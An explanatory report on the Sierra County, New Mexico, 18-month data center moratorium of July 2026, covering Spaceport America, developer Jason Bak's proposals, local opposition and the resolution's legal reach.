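# The Sierra County, New Mexico, data center moratorium of July 2026

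## What did Sierra County decide, and what is Spaceport America?

On July 21, 2026, the three commissioners of Sierra County, in southern New Mexico, voted unanimously to halt data center development for 18 months. A Canadian developer had proposed a data center at Spaceport America, a state-owned launch site in the county, and residents who opposed the plan filled the meeting room in Truth or Consequences, the county seat. Two other New Mexico counties, Socorro and Santa Fe, had already voted for similar pauses (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico county adopts data center moratorium as residents protest Spaceport proposal*).

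The moratorium, Resolution 2026-51, expires in January 2028. Its effect on the spaceport is less clear, because the spaceport stands on land held by the state rather than the county.

### The county

About 11,400 people live in Sierra County's roughly 4,200 square miles, fewer than three per square mile. The population fell slightly, from 11,527 in 2021 to 11,395 in 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Resident Population in Sierra County, NM* (2026). The median age is 57.6, compared with about 39 nationally, median household income is $41,600 a year, and 37.4% of people are in work, according to SimpleMaps' *Sierra County NM United States*, which draws on the 2024 American Community Survey. The University of New Mexico's *Sierra County Profile*, which uses data from around 2018, lists more than a third of residents as 65 or over and a quarter as below the poverty line.

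Truth or Consequences is the county's largest town and draws visitors to its hot springs. Elephant Butte, a few miles away, sits beside a reservoir of the same name on the Rio Grande. At the July meeting, several speakers cited the low reservoir as proof that the county had no water to spare, according to the Sierra County Citizen's *Sierra County commissioners unanimously endorse 18-month moratorium to thwart data center*.

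In its resolution, Sierra County (2026) says its economy has historically relied on farming, ranching, tourism, outdoor recreation, retirement communities and natural resources. But Data USA's *Sierra County, NM* counts about 3,460 employed people, including 756 in health care and social assistance, 527 in retail and 372 in education. These accounts can both be true, because an aging county needs clinics and shops, and ranching uses a lot of land but few workers. Just two ranches in the spaceport area leased 90,000 acres from the state and federal governments, according to *Land lease pacts signed for Spaceport* (2006).

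A three-member Board of County Commissioners governs the county. At the time of the vote, James Paxon was chairman, Hank Hopkins was vice-chairman and Sandy Jones held the third seat. The board's resolution also reaffirmed the county's support for aerospace work at the spaceport. Spaceport America's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists Paxon as vice-chair of the regional board that handles surplus revenue from the local spaceport tax.

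### Data centers and why they come to the desert

A data center is a building full of computers that store data or run software, including AI. The computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so they need cooling whenever they run. AI has raised demand for data centers because training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and every answer the model gives afterwards takes more computing.

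Four terms come up throughout the argument over the Sierra County proposal:

- A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, and one megawatt sustained for an hour is one megawatt-hour of energy.
- An acre-foot is the water that covers one acre one foot deep, about 326,000 gallons.
- Evaporative cooling removes heat by evaporating water, which the operator must replace continuously.
- Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid and so needs little new water after the first fill.

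Evaporative cooling tends to use less electricity but more water than a closed loop. Charles Hurley, the spaceport's spokesperson, said in the Sierra County Citizen's *Defeat of Socorro data center has some worrying about relocation* that the developer's cooling system "requires only one fill", which would make it a closed loop.

The largest data centers, which the industry calls hyperscale, usually draw a hundred megawatts or more. Project Jupiter, an extreme example, is under construction for OpenAI and Oracle in Doña Ana County, just south of Sierra County. The campus covers 1,400 acres and has a planned investment of $165 billion. Its 2,500-megawatt supply could power more than half of New Mexico, according to WNYC's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*. The spaceport proposal was for about 50 acres, so Project Jupiter is a poor guide to what the smaller project would have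 consumed, but it helps explain why people in the region were paying attention.

One reason developers look at remote land is space, particularly if they want to generate their own solar power next door. The developer behind the spaceport proposal also wanted 10,000 acres in Socorro County for a data center and solar array. That plan stalled in June 2026, partly because its partner, the university New Mexico Tech, lacked enough suitable land, as Bowling reported.

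Another possible reason is light regulation. When Hill County, a rural county in Texas, approved a one-year pause, one of its commissioners told the Texas Tribune that data center companies had "found a sweet spot in the state that has limited regulations". This is a local official's view of the companies' motives, but rural counties often do have few rules. Socorro County has no zoning because its farmers and ranchers have historically opposed government telling them what to do on their land, according to KANW's *New Mexico county adopts yearlong data center moratorium* (2026).

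### What a moratorium is for

In a moratorium, a government stops approving one kind of project for a fixed period while officials study it and decide whether to write new rules. Without the pause, a developer could get approval under the old rules while the new ones were still in draft.

Local governments across the United States have adopted moratoriums on data centers. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) found a significant number by March 2026, particularly in Michigan but also in Georgia, Kansas, Wisconsin, Indiana and several other states. It attributed them largely to the speed and scale of hyperscale and AI-driven proposals.

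Counties use moratoriums in different ways. Socorro County used its one-year moratorium to start forming an advisory committee of experts and residents, which will study data centers and recommend regulations. Bowling (2026) reported in *Santa Fe County becomes latest New Mexico community to adopt data center* that Santa Fe County stopped issuing development permits for data centers for 18 months to give its staff time. Sierra County's commissioners also gave themselves 18 months for studies and to decide whether the county needs new ordinances, or local laws that bind the public.

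Some people in the room in July thought this was the wrong approach. Nate Stephens, a developer in Truth or Consequences, told the commissioners that a moratorium "is not a strategy, it is a pause", and asked them to set up a task force on the county's resources instead. He has a point if the studies never happen, since a moratorium that simply runs out leaves the law where it was. (A task force without a moratorium has the opposite weakness: a project could win approval before the task force reported.)

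A county can withhold its permits and support, so a moratorium has the most effect on projects that need one or the other. A project on state land may need neither, which is why the spaceport's ownership matters so much here.

### How New Mexico came to build a spaceport

Spaceport America lies in a desert basin called the Jornada del Muerto, about 19 miles from Truth or Consequences and 48 from Las Cruces. *Spaceport America Overview*, by its executive director, Scott McLaughlin (2025), dates the project to 1990. The state's advantages for a spaceport were its sparse population, high elevation, dry weather and more than 340 days of sunshine a year. The site also adjoins White Sands Missile Range, an Army test range with 6,000 square miles of restricted airspace that airliners must fly around.

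The site's intended purpose changed more than once. Planners first wanted a landing place for capsules returning from orbit. In the 1990s they turned to launching orbital vehicles such as Lockheed Martin's VentureStar, which the company never finished. In October 2004 a privately built craft won a $10 million prize for private spaceflight, and space tourism began to look commercially viable. In 2005 New Mexico passed its Spaceport Development Act and first contacted Virgin Galactic, Richard Branson's space tourism company.

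In 2006 the Legislature authorized construction money on three conditions. The state had to sign a major customer, at least two counties had to raise a tax for the project, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to license the site. Voters in Doña Ana and Sierra counties approved the tax. The FAA's *Record of Decision* (2008) gave environmental approval for a license covering suborbital launches, both vertical and from a runway. Virgin Galactic signed a 20-year lease soon afterwards, and the spaceport opened in October 2011. McLaughlin puts the total cost at about $250 million, all of it New Mexico public money.

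The environmental study for the license covered the aerospace programs and supporting infrastructure that planners could foresee in 2007 and 2008. In August 2025, McLaughlin told legislators that the spaceport must update the study to continue development.

The site has three working areas, miles apart. Virgin Galactic and the operators of high-altitude solar-powered aircraft use the 12,000-foot runway. UP Aerospace, the oldest tenant, has flown 22 small rockets from the vertical launch area since 2006. The spaceport reserves the third area for research that needs isolation, and SpinLaunch has built a giant vacuum centrifuge there to throw payloads into the sky. Other customers have less to do with space. The Air Force's Thunderbirds display team trains at the spaceport in winter, and the company Precision AI has tested crop-spraying drones there.

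Virgin Galactic matters most to the spaceport's budget, and it has not flown passengers since June 8, 2024, when it stopped to build a new generation of ships. The spaceport's operating revenue fell from about $8.9 million in the 2024 fiscal year to about $6.1 million in 2025, and lower fees from Virgin Galactic accounted for about $1.7 million of the drop. McLaughlin's plan for the following five years included finding new tenants and other sources of revenue, and a data center would fit that plan. But the authority had been working with the developer since 2021, three years before the flights stopped, so the lost fees cannot explain how the idea started.

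The flights are also coming back, though later than 2026, the year the spaceport forecast in its report for 2024. Virgin Galactic flew the first of its new ships, Apeiron, from its Arizona factory to the spaceport on October 28, 2026 (Boyle, 2026, *Virgin Galactic Flies Next-Gen Space Plane to New Home With New Name*). Commercial flights should begin early in the second quarter of 2027, according to David (2026), in *Virgin Galactic’s Suborbital Aperion Spaceship Arrives at New Mexico’s Spaceport America*.

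### Who controls the land

The spaceport is on state trust land, which New Mexico received from the United States around statehood and holds to earn money for schools and other public beneficiaries. The State Land Office, under an elected Commissioner of Public Lands, manages that land and is the spaceport's landlord.

The tenant is the New Mexico Spaceport Authority, a state agency that owns and runs the facilities. According to its bylaws (New Mexico Spaceport Authority, 2023), the property covers 18,461.45 acres and the lease began on January 1, 2007. Ranchers were already leasing the land, so the authority first had to reach agreements with two ranches, Bar Cross and Lewis Cain, which each received an initial payment of more than $600,000. The plan at the time was for the spaceport itself to occupy 1,000 acres, with the other 17,000 as a buffer. This partly explains why a site with a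 runway and a few hangars has land to offer others.

A nine-member board with seven voting members governs the authority. The governor appoints six of the voting members with the state senate's consent. One of those six must live in Sierra County, but the county commission doesn't appoint any board members. The state's secretary of economic development, or a designee, holds the seventh voting seat and chairs the board.

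The authority's bylaws require it to develop and lease "space-related projects" and to help attract new industries to the state. A data center fits the industrial purpose better than the space one, and the bylaws do not make clear which should govern.

Companies can hold land at the spaceport by signing a sublease with the authority, but the state land commissioner, as landlord, must also approve it. Under the New Mexico State Land Office's *Business Leasing* (2001), a sublease is any arrangement in which a leaseholder gives someone else the use or possession of trust land, or control of the improvements on it. A sublease is void without the commissioner's approval. The commissioner can attach conditions, or can approve certain subleases in advance by writing them into the main lease.

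On September 3, 2026, Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard used that veto to block any data center at the spaceport (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner shoots down Canadian data center company’s pitch*). Aetherion, a company belonging to the Canadian developer Jason Bak, had hoped to become a subtenant there.

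## Who wanted to build at Spaceport America, and what?

Bak lives in Vancouver and runs Green Data, a company that also goes by Green Data Centers and Green Data Center Real Estate Inc. He represented Aetherion in talks with the spaceport, which began in 2021 and had not produced a signed lease five years later. Meanwhile, he proposed a second data center in neighboring Socorro County, on 200 times as much land. When that plan collapsed in June 2026, people in Sierra County began asking whether he would turn to the spaceport instead.

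### Bak's earlier projects

Neither Bak nor Green Data has built a data center, and Bak does not dispute this. In *A Canadian developer's New Mexico data center pitch may be dying*, Bowling (2026) traced two projects that Bak had proposed in Illinois and never completed.

The first was in Murphysboro, a town of about 7,000 in a region that was losing its coal jobs. In 2016 the mayor, Will Stephens, read a press release about Solar Alliance, a Canadian solar company that Bak then led, and asked the company to consider investing in the town. Bak planned to turn an empty packaging factory into a cryptocurrency mine, where computers earn digital currency by performing calculations, and to power it with solar panels. William Shatner, the *Star Trek* actor, endorsed the idea in 2018. Bak never built the mine. For a while the factory housed the headquarters of a company he formed to send masks and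 COVID-19 tests to Canada, and the project ended in 2023.

By 2021 Bak was bidding for part of a former Motorola campus in Harvard, another small Illinois town, where he wanted to put a solar-powered data center. Stephens, who learned of the bid from a newspaper, remembered thinking that Bak couldn't "even keep the grass mowed" in Murphysboro. Stephens told Bowling that Bak's record was "all style and no substance". The Harvard deal fell through in 2022.

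Bak blames the first failure on conditions in Murphysboro, saying that the local utility could not supply enough power and that faults in the building's foundation changed the project's economics. He compared a developer's projects to planted seeds, some of which grow and some of which don't, and pointed to wind farms he had developed in Ireland and British Columbia. In May 2026 he told Bowling (2026, *Attendees commandeer New Mexico Tech town hall*) that other Green Data executives had built numerous data centers and that he had designed one that was never built. He added that Elon Musk had no experience with rockets before he built them.

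His answer is partly fair. Developers do abandon sites when the power or the building proves inadequate, and the wind farms are relevant experience for someone who proposes to generate his own electricity. But his colleagues' experience was with other companies' data centers, and in New Mexico he was proposing an unusual design that would run on solar power and take its water from the air. Joe Gonzales, who chairs the Socorro County commission, called the company "too green".

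### From the spaceport to Socorro

Bak approached the spaceport while his Illinois projects were stalling. In 2024 spaceport officials introduced him to the leaders of New Mexico Tech, a state university in Socorro. A spaceport spokesperson told Bowling that Bak had asked for the introduction.

His talks with the spaceport continued at the same time. In September 2025 McLaughlin gave state legislators a slide on business development that listed "Negotiations underway for a solar-powered data center" first, followed by prospects such as hypersonic and defense testing. The spaceport had therefore disclosed the talks nine months before they became a local controversy, but without naming the developer or giving the size of the project. Many residents first heard of the talks in the summer of 2026. Suzanne Carlstedt, who had supported the spaceport, told the county commissioners in July that she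 felt "a sense of betrayal" when she learned that the talks began in 2021, the Sierra County Citizen reported.

Bak said he "saw the potential for something larger" in Socorro. *Green Data Socorro*, an entry in the industry directory Data Center Map, lists a 2,000-megawatt data center west of Socorro Peak, with a 10,000-megawatt solar farm and possibly small nuclear reactors to power it. The data center's capacity would be close to Project Jupiter's 2,500 megawatts. Green Data would have focused on the power infrastructure and left the computing to tenants.

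Bak planned to get the "vast majority" of the water from atmospheric water generation, which draws water from the air. He also talked of a factory to make the solar panels, with as many as 580 jobs. He told Bowling that if the project worked in New Mexico, it would work in many other places.

In January 2026, Bak and the university signed a letter of intent, a preliminary agreement to explore a deal. Residents learned of the plan only in March, when Bak described it to the trustees of the local electric cooperative. The university's president, Michael Jackson, had financial reasons to listen to Bak. Paterson reports in *The Battle of Socorro (New Mexico)* that Jackson said legislators wanted universities to become more "self-sufficient" but had not filled a $7 million gap that a study had found in New Mexico Tech's funding.

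By June 1, a petition against a data center in Socorro County had 4,644 signatures. The county had 16,505 people at the 2020 census, but the petition was online and some signers may have lived elsewhere. The university's alumni association objected to what it called a "secret, sole source project process" and to the lack of feasibility and engineering studies. KANW reported that Gabe Vasquez, a Democratic member of Congress from New Mexico, complained of "limited transparency and a lack of clear answers".

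About 200 people came to a town hall at the university on May 19. The three chairs that organizers had put on the stage for Green Data's executives stayed empty for nearly four hours while residents took over the meeting. Most objections were about water, the power grid and the desert landscape. Some speakers also feared that construction would stir up contaminated dust from the university's old depleted uranium tests, or that the data center would interfere with the Very Large Array, a radio observatory about 50 miles west of Socorro.

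Bak told the audience that the industry had dealt badly with communities and that he intended to do something different. Jackson said he was arranging to inspect Bak's atmospheric water generator because he did not yet know whether it could work at the scale a large data center would need.

### Why New Mexico Tech withdrew

Two weeks later, on June 2, Jackson announced that the university and Green Data had agreed not to renew the letter of intent. He gave land as the main reason in his letter to the campus, which appears in New Mexico Tech's *Proposed Data Center Information* (2026). The project needed roughly 16 square miles in one block, and the university had less than half that. He also listed unsettled questions about the type of solar array and the possible use of geothermal energy, and said the university would need a neutral third party to evaluate the project.

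The talks ended before any such evaluation. *Data Center Town Hall* (2026), New Mexico Tech's slides for the May meeting, described a review in several phases. Staff would only gather information and identify questions in the first phase, and outside experts would begin verifying the answers in later ones. The university had provisionally scheduled town halls through September. According to Jackson's letter, the decision to end the talks came during the first phase, so the university neither confirmed nor refuted Bak's claims about water and power.

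The shortage of land was real, but the university could presumably have checked its holdings before it signed anything in January. The timing suggests that the opposition mattered too, since Jackson withdrew two weeks after the town hall and a week before Socorro County's commissioners were due to vote on their moratorium. He did not give the protests as a reason, but he wrote that any future talks would have to address the concerns of individuals and of Magdalena, a nearby village that had passed a resolution about the project.

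Jackson said the university might reconsider if the project's scope changed, if more land became available or, "most importantly", if there were "an operational reference facility". He meant a data center of similar design that had been running long enough to provide real data on its performance. Some residents had expected the plan to return in some form. After an early vote on the county's moratorium in May, Allan Sauter told a reporter he hoped the project was not "like a vampire" that would come back to haunt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Socorro County Officials in New Mexico Agree to Vote*.

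### The pilot at the spaceport

On June 25, Hurley, the spaceport's spokesperson, confirmed the talks to the Sierra County Citizen. The developer wanted to use the 50 acres near Engle, in the desert east of Truth or Consequences, for "an innovative testing and demonstration facility" for a "sustainable, high-performance computer center". Solar panels on the site would "minimize reliance on the local power grid", though the facility might still draw some power from it. Hurley said the two sides had not finalized a lease.

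On July 21, the day of the county's vote, he told Bowling that the spaceport had signed no lease, construction agreement or development agreement with Green Data and was not talking to any other data center developer.

The plan may not have stopped at 50 acres. In its resolution, Sierra County refers to a proposal for "one or more data centers at or associated with Spaceport America", and the Sierra County Citizen reported in July that the Spaceport Authority had looked at a small data center "and possibly more". Neither gives a size or date for anything beyond the first data center.

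This pilot might have become the reference facility that Jackson wanted, but no source says that Bak, the spaceport or the university intended it to, so the connection is an inference. Some circumstantial evidence supports it. Bak was the developer behind both projects and proposed solar power for each, the spaceport had introduced him to the university, and Hurley described the smaller project as a demonstration. But Bak was talking to the spaceport about three years before he met the university's leaders and about five years before Jackson set his condition, so the pilot cannot have started as a response to that condition.

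A working pilot would also have answered only some of the university's questions. It could have shown how well the cooling loop held its water and, if it had a water generator, how much water the generator collected in dry air, but not what thousands of acres of solar panels would do to the desert. Nor would it have given the university the land it lacked. Still, Bak had never finished a data center, and he could have shown a completed pilot to officials in Socorro or anywhere else, so it mattered more to his plans than its 50 acres would suggest.

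### The closed meeting of August 19

Tom Sharpe's *Proposal for new data center back on the drawing board*, in the Sierra County Citizen, reports that Bak met privately with local officials four weeks after the county's vote to discuss building at or near the spaceport. Those present included James Prendamano, chief executive of PreReal Investments; Rolf Hechler and Gary Whitehead, the mayor and city manager of Truth or Consequences; and Richard Holcomb, the mayor of Elephant Butte. Paxon, the chairman of the county commission, joined by phone.

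Nobody had announced the meeting to the public. Paxon said the state's open-meetings rules did not apply because no other members of the county's or the cities' governing bodies took part, so none of those bodies had a quorum (the minimum number of members needed to act). For the three-member county commission, a quorum would be two. The Citizen names only some of the participants, so his argument depends on his own account of who was there. In June, he had said he would be transparent with the public about any data center proposal he heard of.

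The public found out because Holcomb recorded the discussion and used a program to turn the recording into a transcript and a summary. Project Consequences, the residents' group that opposes data centers in the county, obtained both, but the Citizen does not explain how.

The transcript is full of errors and does not identify the speakers. Sharpe inferred some of their identities from the subjects they raised and the names others used, so even the attributions to Bak are presumptions. Sharpe also first reported the electrical load as 5,000 megawatts, then corrected it to 5 after a reader pointed out the error. The transcript is still the most detailed public description of the spaceport project, but its numbers come from a developer's sales pitch and were transcribed by faulty software.

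A speaker, presumably Bak, described two buildings of 11,000 square feet, each drawing about 5 megawatts. Solar panels and batteries would supply the electricity. A closed loop would hold about 15,000 gallons of water, which atmospheric water generators would draw from the air. According to the developer, one unit could produce 125,000 gallons a year, and the spaceport could use the surplus. Skeptics doubted that the machines would work in a dry climate. A speaker answered that they could run only in the monsoon season, the wetter part of the summer.

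In June, Hurley had said the cooling system needed only one fill, but the August speaker said operators would top up the loop regularly and flush it every 10 to 15 years. He said the fluid contained "food grade" chemicals and no "forever" chemicals, the industrial compounds that barely break down in the environment. He also said nobody would want to drink it, because it would pick up plastic, metal and lead, though at levels far below environmental limits.

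The Citizen presented this as a new and deliberately small proposal, but it may have been the June project in more detail. Sharpe said the solar panels for 5 megawatts would take 20 to 25 acres, so two 5-megawatt buildings would need 40 to 50 acres, about the area Hurley had described. The speaker who told the meeting that the data center would be less than one or two percent of the size of Project Jupiter was presumably also Bak. That is correct by electrical load, since 10 megawatts is 0.4% of Project Jupiter's 2,500.

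Much of the conversation was about politics. Participants worried that the November election might make the county less willing to accept a data center. They preferred to work with Crystal Diamond Brantley, a state senator who was not up for re-election, rather than with Rebecca Dow, a state representative who was. A speaker whom Sharpe took to be Prendamano complained that five years of talks was "not the speed of business" and that state land "should have nothing to do with Sierra County".

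Another speaker called the opposition "an international funded effort of disinformation on social media". He seems to have had no evidence, because he then said he would love someone to study who the opponents were and who funded them. He suggested using public records requests.

The land commissioner blocked the project on September 3. McLaughlin then told Bowling that he would abide by the decision but might work with Bak after any applicable moratorium expired. He said that resuming the talks "will be up to Aetherion and Jason Bak". Bak did not respond to Bowling's request for comment.

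## How did the commission come to pass a moratorium on July 21, 2026?

Four weeks before the vote, the chairman of the county commission denied that anyone had proposed a data center in Sierra County. Two days later, the spaceport confirmed talks with a developer. The commission's July 21 agenda included a resolution against data centers, which the commissioners changed into a moratorium during the meeting.

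### The June 23 meeting

The worry had spread from Socorro County, where commissioners voted unanimously and without discussion on May 12 to begin considering a moratorium (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico county officials approve process to consider data center moratorium*). They adopted one on June 9, a week after New Mexico Tech dropped Bak's plan.

On June 23, four people spoke against a data center during public comment at the Sierra County commission's regular meeting. The commission's *Regular Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that Sulome Anderson of Monticello opposed "the rumor that an AI data Center is being considered" and cover the other three speakers in a single line.

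The Sierra County Citizen reported that Anderson talked about the light and noise a data center would produce and the electricity and cooling water it would need in a dry county. She said a data center in Georgia had recently made household taps run dry. Kyle Smith asked the commissioners for a moratorium. June Russett granted that the spaceport idea might be "purely rumor" but said residents were coming early because of what was happening elsewhere in the country.

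When people clapped, Paxon told them to stop or "I will ask the sheriff to escort you out". Smith answered that the applause showed support for a ban and that nobody meant it as disrespect. Paxon also denied that anyone had proposed putting a data center at the spaceport. The Citizen reported both the warning and the denial, which the clerk's minutes leave out.

Hopkins and Jones said nothing about the subject during the meeting. Afterwards, Jones told the Citizen that he had heard talk of a data center at the spaceport. He was already skeptical. He thought it could cause trouble for White Sands Missile Range, and said the spaceport "barely has enough water to do their own operations".

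So at least one commissioner knew of the idea while the chairman was denying it. It is harder to say whether Paxon knew. He was on the regional board that handles surplus spaceport tax money, and the spaceport's director had mentioned a solar-powered data center to legislators the previous September, but neither fact shows that anyone had told him. The spaceport had not finalized a lease, and he may have meant only that nobody had brought a proposal to the county. Either way, the residents left without learning that the project they had asked about existed.

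Opposing the data center meant opposing the spaceport, which the commissioners dealt with regularly. That same day, they approved a road closure that the Spaceport Authority had requested for July and told their staff to find out who owned the land under the spaceport road, because Jones thought the county needed a wider right of way.

### Project Consequences

The residents who organized against the data center called themselves Project Consequences, presumably after the county seat and perhaps with Project Jupiter in mind. Bowling describes them as a grassroots group of local people but gives no founding date, membership or list of officers, and the Citizen's reports on the June and July meetings don't name the group. Anderson is the clearest link between the first complaints and the later campaign. She spoke on June 23, and Bowling quoted her after the July vote and again in September,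 when the land commissioner blocked the project.

Residents' visible efforts before July 21 were to ask for a moratorium and then turn out in large numbers. The clerk listed 14 members of the public and others at the June meeting, but the list is incomplete because it omits two of the four speakers. More than 60 people came in July.

In between, on June 25, the spaceport's spokesperson, Hurley, confirmed the talks, so residents no longer had to rely on a rumor. State Representative Rebecca Dow asked Bak about water, energy and economic effects, but he did not respond, according to Alice Hutchins, a Truth or Consequences resident who spoke at the July meeting. On June 30 Santa Fe County commissioners adopted an 18-month moratorium, which they had lengthened from 12 months after public comment (Santa Fe County, 2026). On July 9 Micaela Lara Cadena, a Democratic state representative from Mesilla,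 discussed plans on the radio station KSFR for a statewide moratorium bill in the 2027 legislative session (Davis, 2026).

Sierra County's deadline for agenda items is 5 p.m. on the Monday of the week before a meeting, which was July 13 for the July 21 meeting. If the county kept to that deadline, someone had submitted a resolution against data centers within 18 days of Hurley's statement. The Sierra County Commission's *Agenda* (2026) lists it last of eight resolutions, under the title "Resolution Opposing Development of Large-Scale Data Centers Within Sierra County", which does not mention a moratorium.

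The commission must therefore have heard opposition to data centers before the crowd came in July. The June speakers may well have been the first to raise it, since Smith had asked for a moratorium and data centers weren't on the county's June agenda.

### The July 21 hearing

The meeting began at 10 a.m. on July 21 and lasted roughly three hours. The agenda and the adopted resolution both bear that date, and D’Ammassa (2026) had published *Sierra County enacts 18-month data center moratorium in surprise vote* by 1:10 that afternoon. A later story in the Sierra County Citizen mistakenly dates the vote to July 14.

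The Sierra County Citizen reported that about half of the 60 or more people present spoke against data centers. It said the "vast majority" of the crowd wanted to block them and called Joan Baker "one of the few" who spoke in favor. If 30 people each used the full three minutes the commission allowed, their comments would have taken an hour and a half, or about half the meeting.

Most of the opponents' comments reported in the paper were about water, trust or the local economy. Some speakers pointed to falling groundwater as well as the low reservoir. Steve Green, a former mayor of Truth or Consequences, said the hot aquifer under the town's Hot Springs District was also in danger. Suzanne Carlstedt, who said she was "no water expert", asked why she should assume the spaceport would not "blithely negotiate away the water that supplies our faucets".

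In the Citizen's account, nobody addressed Hurley's claim that the cooling system would need to be filled only once. If that claim was right, much of the argument about water applied less to this data center than to others. But residents had no figures they could check, because Hurley had given no volume and the developer's estimate of 15,000 gallons did not come out until after the August meeting.

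This helps explain why so many of them talked about trust. Hutchins accused Bak of "stonewalling, misinformation and blatant lies". Her example was his silence when Dow asked him questions, which supports the charge of stonewalling but not the other two. Monica Miller wanted to know who would make the decision and whether everyone in the county could vote on it. She said that after five years of talks, it sounded like "almost a done deal".

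Connie Brown warned that grand development projects often destroy local economies. She cited the spread of deserts in China in the late twentieth century, which she blamed on overgrazing, land clearing and industrial development, though this is a loose comparison to a data center. She also said that the spaceport's backers had promised the county huge financial benefits, and that residents had instead ended up paying a quarter-percent sales tax to fund it. People who felt let down by the spaceport were hard to persuade that another project would benefit them.

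The opponents agreed on stopping this project but not on whether any data center could be acceptable. Dawz Cochran, a farmer who had come mainly to ask for help with flooding on his land, told the commissioners that nobody should build data centers. He said he would rather see the money go to tourism and small businesses. After the vote, Anderson told Bowling that the campaign "wasn't about saying 'no' to technology" but about protecting water, families and the county's way of life.

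Baker, who asked the commissioners to table the resolution, works for Local 412, a construction trade union. The Citizen reports that she lives in Los Lunas, where Meta runs a data center, and identifies no other speaker as living outside the county. She said she had formed a nonprofit to train "disengaged youth" from Sierra and three other counties for construction work. She asked the commissioners where these trainees would find jobs, and said they would probably leave for Santa Teresa, El Paso or Pecos, Texas, where companies were already building data centers. She also asked people not to add to the "hype or misinformation" of the movement against data centers.

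Her point about young people leaving is serious in an aging county, but it supports construction in general better than it supports this project. Builders move on when they finish, and a 50-acre pilot would not have kept them busy for long.

Nate Stephens, the developer who called a moratorium "a pause" rather than a strategy, said the Las Palomas gap had geothermal energy, deep brackish (slightly salty) water and valuable minerals that could support a new kind of industrial district. He proposed a task force to study these resources before the county approved or rejected anything. He thought a county that began with a prohibition might never study its resources properly.

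### Opposition across party lines

David Mooney, a Democrat running against Dow, a Republican, for her state House seat, also spoke against data centers. He said he had watched Project Jupiter from a "front row seat" and that companies came to New Mexico because they thought they could take advantage of its people. He offered to team up with Dow if she joined the fight, and said the issue was "bigger than party politics".

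A candidate has an obvious reason to say this about a popular cause, and the offer also put pressure on his opponent. If Hutchins was right, Dow had questioned Bak about water, but questioning a developer is not the same as opposing him. Mooney's "if" implies that he did not yet count her as an ally.

Better evidence comes from the other side. The participants in the closed August meeting were wary of working through Dow before the election. They evidently believed that supporting a data center could cost a Republican votes in this district, even though President Donald Trump had mocked opponents of data centers as choosing to be "backwards and poor", according to the Citizen.

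Russett had made the same point with national figures in June, telling the commissioners that 75% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed more data centers. The Citizen does not say where she got the numbers. The commissioners' vote in July was unanimous.

### How the resolution became a moratorium

Under the resolution on the agenda, the county would have written to Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham, the state's environment and economic development departments and other state leaders about the effects of data centers on water and the environment. The resolution would not have blocked any construction.

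Jones argued that this was too weak. He mentioned that several Democratic legislators were pushing for a statewide moratorium and said he was "kind of convinced" that the Legislature would look hard at the issue. If the county acted first, he said, that would carry "more weight than just a letter to six people" who would be out of office in six or seven months.

He was right about the governor, who could not run again and was due to leave at the end of the year. The state's departments would remain in January under new leadership, so letters to them could still have been of some use, and the commissioners kept the letters when they added the moratorium. But a new governor and Legislature would not have to read letters sent before they took office, while a county moratorium would still be in force when they met in 2027.

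In Bowling's account, Jones wanted a moratorium mainly as a political signal to legislators. The Citizen, however, reports that he had concerns about how the moratorium was written but supported it because he was worried about local water and electrical power, which fits what he had said by phone in June. He could easily have had both motives.

The two reports also differ on who proposed the change. Bowling credits Jones, but the Citizen says Hopkins first moved a resolution "seeking study of a moratorium on large data centers" and then, after the hearing, moved for the 18-month moratorium. The agenda supports Bowling's account of the first motion, because it lists a statement of opposition, not a request for a study. The adopted resolution keeps the agenda item's title and adds "and imposing 18 month moratorium" to the end.

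Both reporters may be right about the amendment. Jones could have made the argument and Hopkins the formal motion. Hopkins made 13 of the 17 motions in the commission's minutes for June 23. This division of roles would also explain how Jones could call for a moratorium and still have doubts about its wording. But this is a reconstruction. The adopted text does not name a mover, and by late July the county had posted the agenda and packet for the meeting but no minutes on its page of *Meeting Agendas, Minutes, Packets*. The county streams its meetings live on YouTube, according to the same page, so a recording, if the county kept one, would show who made the motion.

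Neither reporter explains why the commissioners chose 18 months. Santa Fe County had picked the same length three weeks earlier, so it is the most likely model. In Sierra County the moratorium went from a suggestion to a unanimous vote in one meeting. Socorro County took a slower approach, in which officials had voted to start the process in May and planned public meetings before deciding on a moratorium. In the Sierra County resolution, which Paxon voted for, the board stated that it "has become aware of a proposal" at the spaceport.

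## What does the resolution order, and how binding is it?

Most of Resolution 2026-51 explains why the commissioners were worried about data centers. The moratorium is one paragraph at the end, and it restrains the county's own government, which will not approve or support a data center for 18 months. The commissioners did not forbid anyone to build one, which would almost certainly have required an ordinance under New Mexico law.

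### What the commissioners wrote

The central findings are about water. The commissioners described Sierra County's supplies as "finite" and "increasingly scarce", citing prolonged drought, growing demand for groundwater and uncertainty about long-term supply. They wrote that data centers often need a lot of water for cooling and "extraordinary amounts of electrical power", and could harm farms, ranches and rural life.

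The commissioners gave no numbers in these findings: no groundwater levels, no estimate of what a data center would use, and no size for the spaceport project. They also did not distinguish evaporative cooling from closed-loop cooling. The findings are a reasonable basis for a pause, since the county says it needs time to find these things out, but they would be a weak basis for a permanent ban.

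After the findings, the board reaffirmed its support for Spaceport America, including aerospace, advanced manufacturing, research, testing and "other compatible industries". It also declared its "firm opposition" to data centers in the county, and specifically to the one at the spaceport. Hurley, the spaceport's spokesperson, had called that project a testing and demonstration facility, so its backers could argue that it was among the uses the board supports. The board evidently disagreed, mainly because of the water and power it expected the project to use.

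The commissioners also declared their opposition before studying anything, so a developer could call the studies a formality. But the studies are supposed to cover economic effects and cooling technologies that use less water, which gives the commissioners a way to change their minds.

The board told county staff to send copies of the resolution to:

- the governor
- the New Mexico Spaceport Authority
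- the State Land Office
- the Office of the State Engineer, which administers water rights
- the state's environment and economic development departments
- the legislators who represent the county

The county manager could add other officials. The board asked those with authority over the project to evaluate its effects on groundwater, farming and the electrical system, along with the cumulative effect of further industrial development. The request is not binding, because a county commission cannot give orders to state agencies.

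### What the wording leaves open

In the final paragraph, the board imposes a moratorium, "to the extent permitted by law", on "the approval or support of any data center development within Sierra County".

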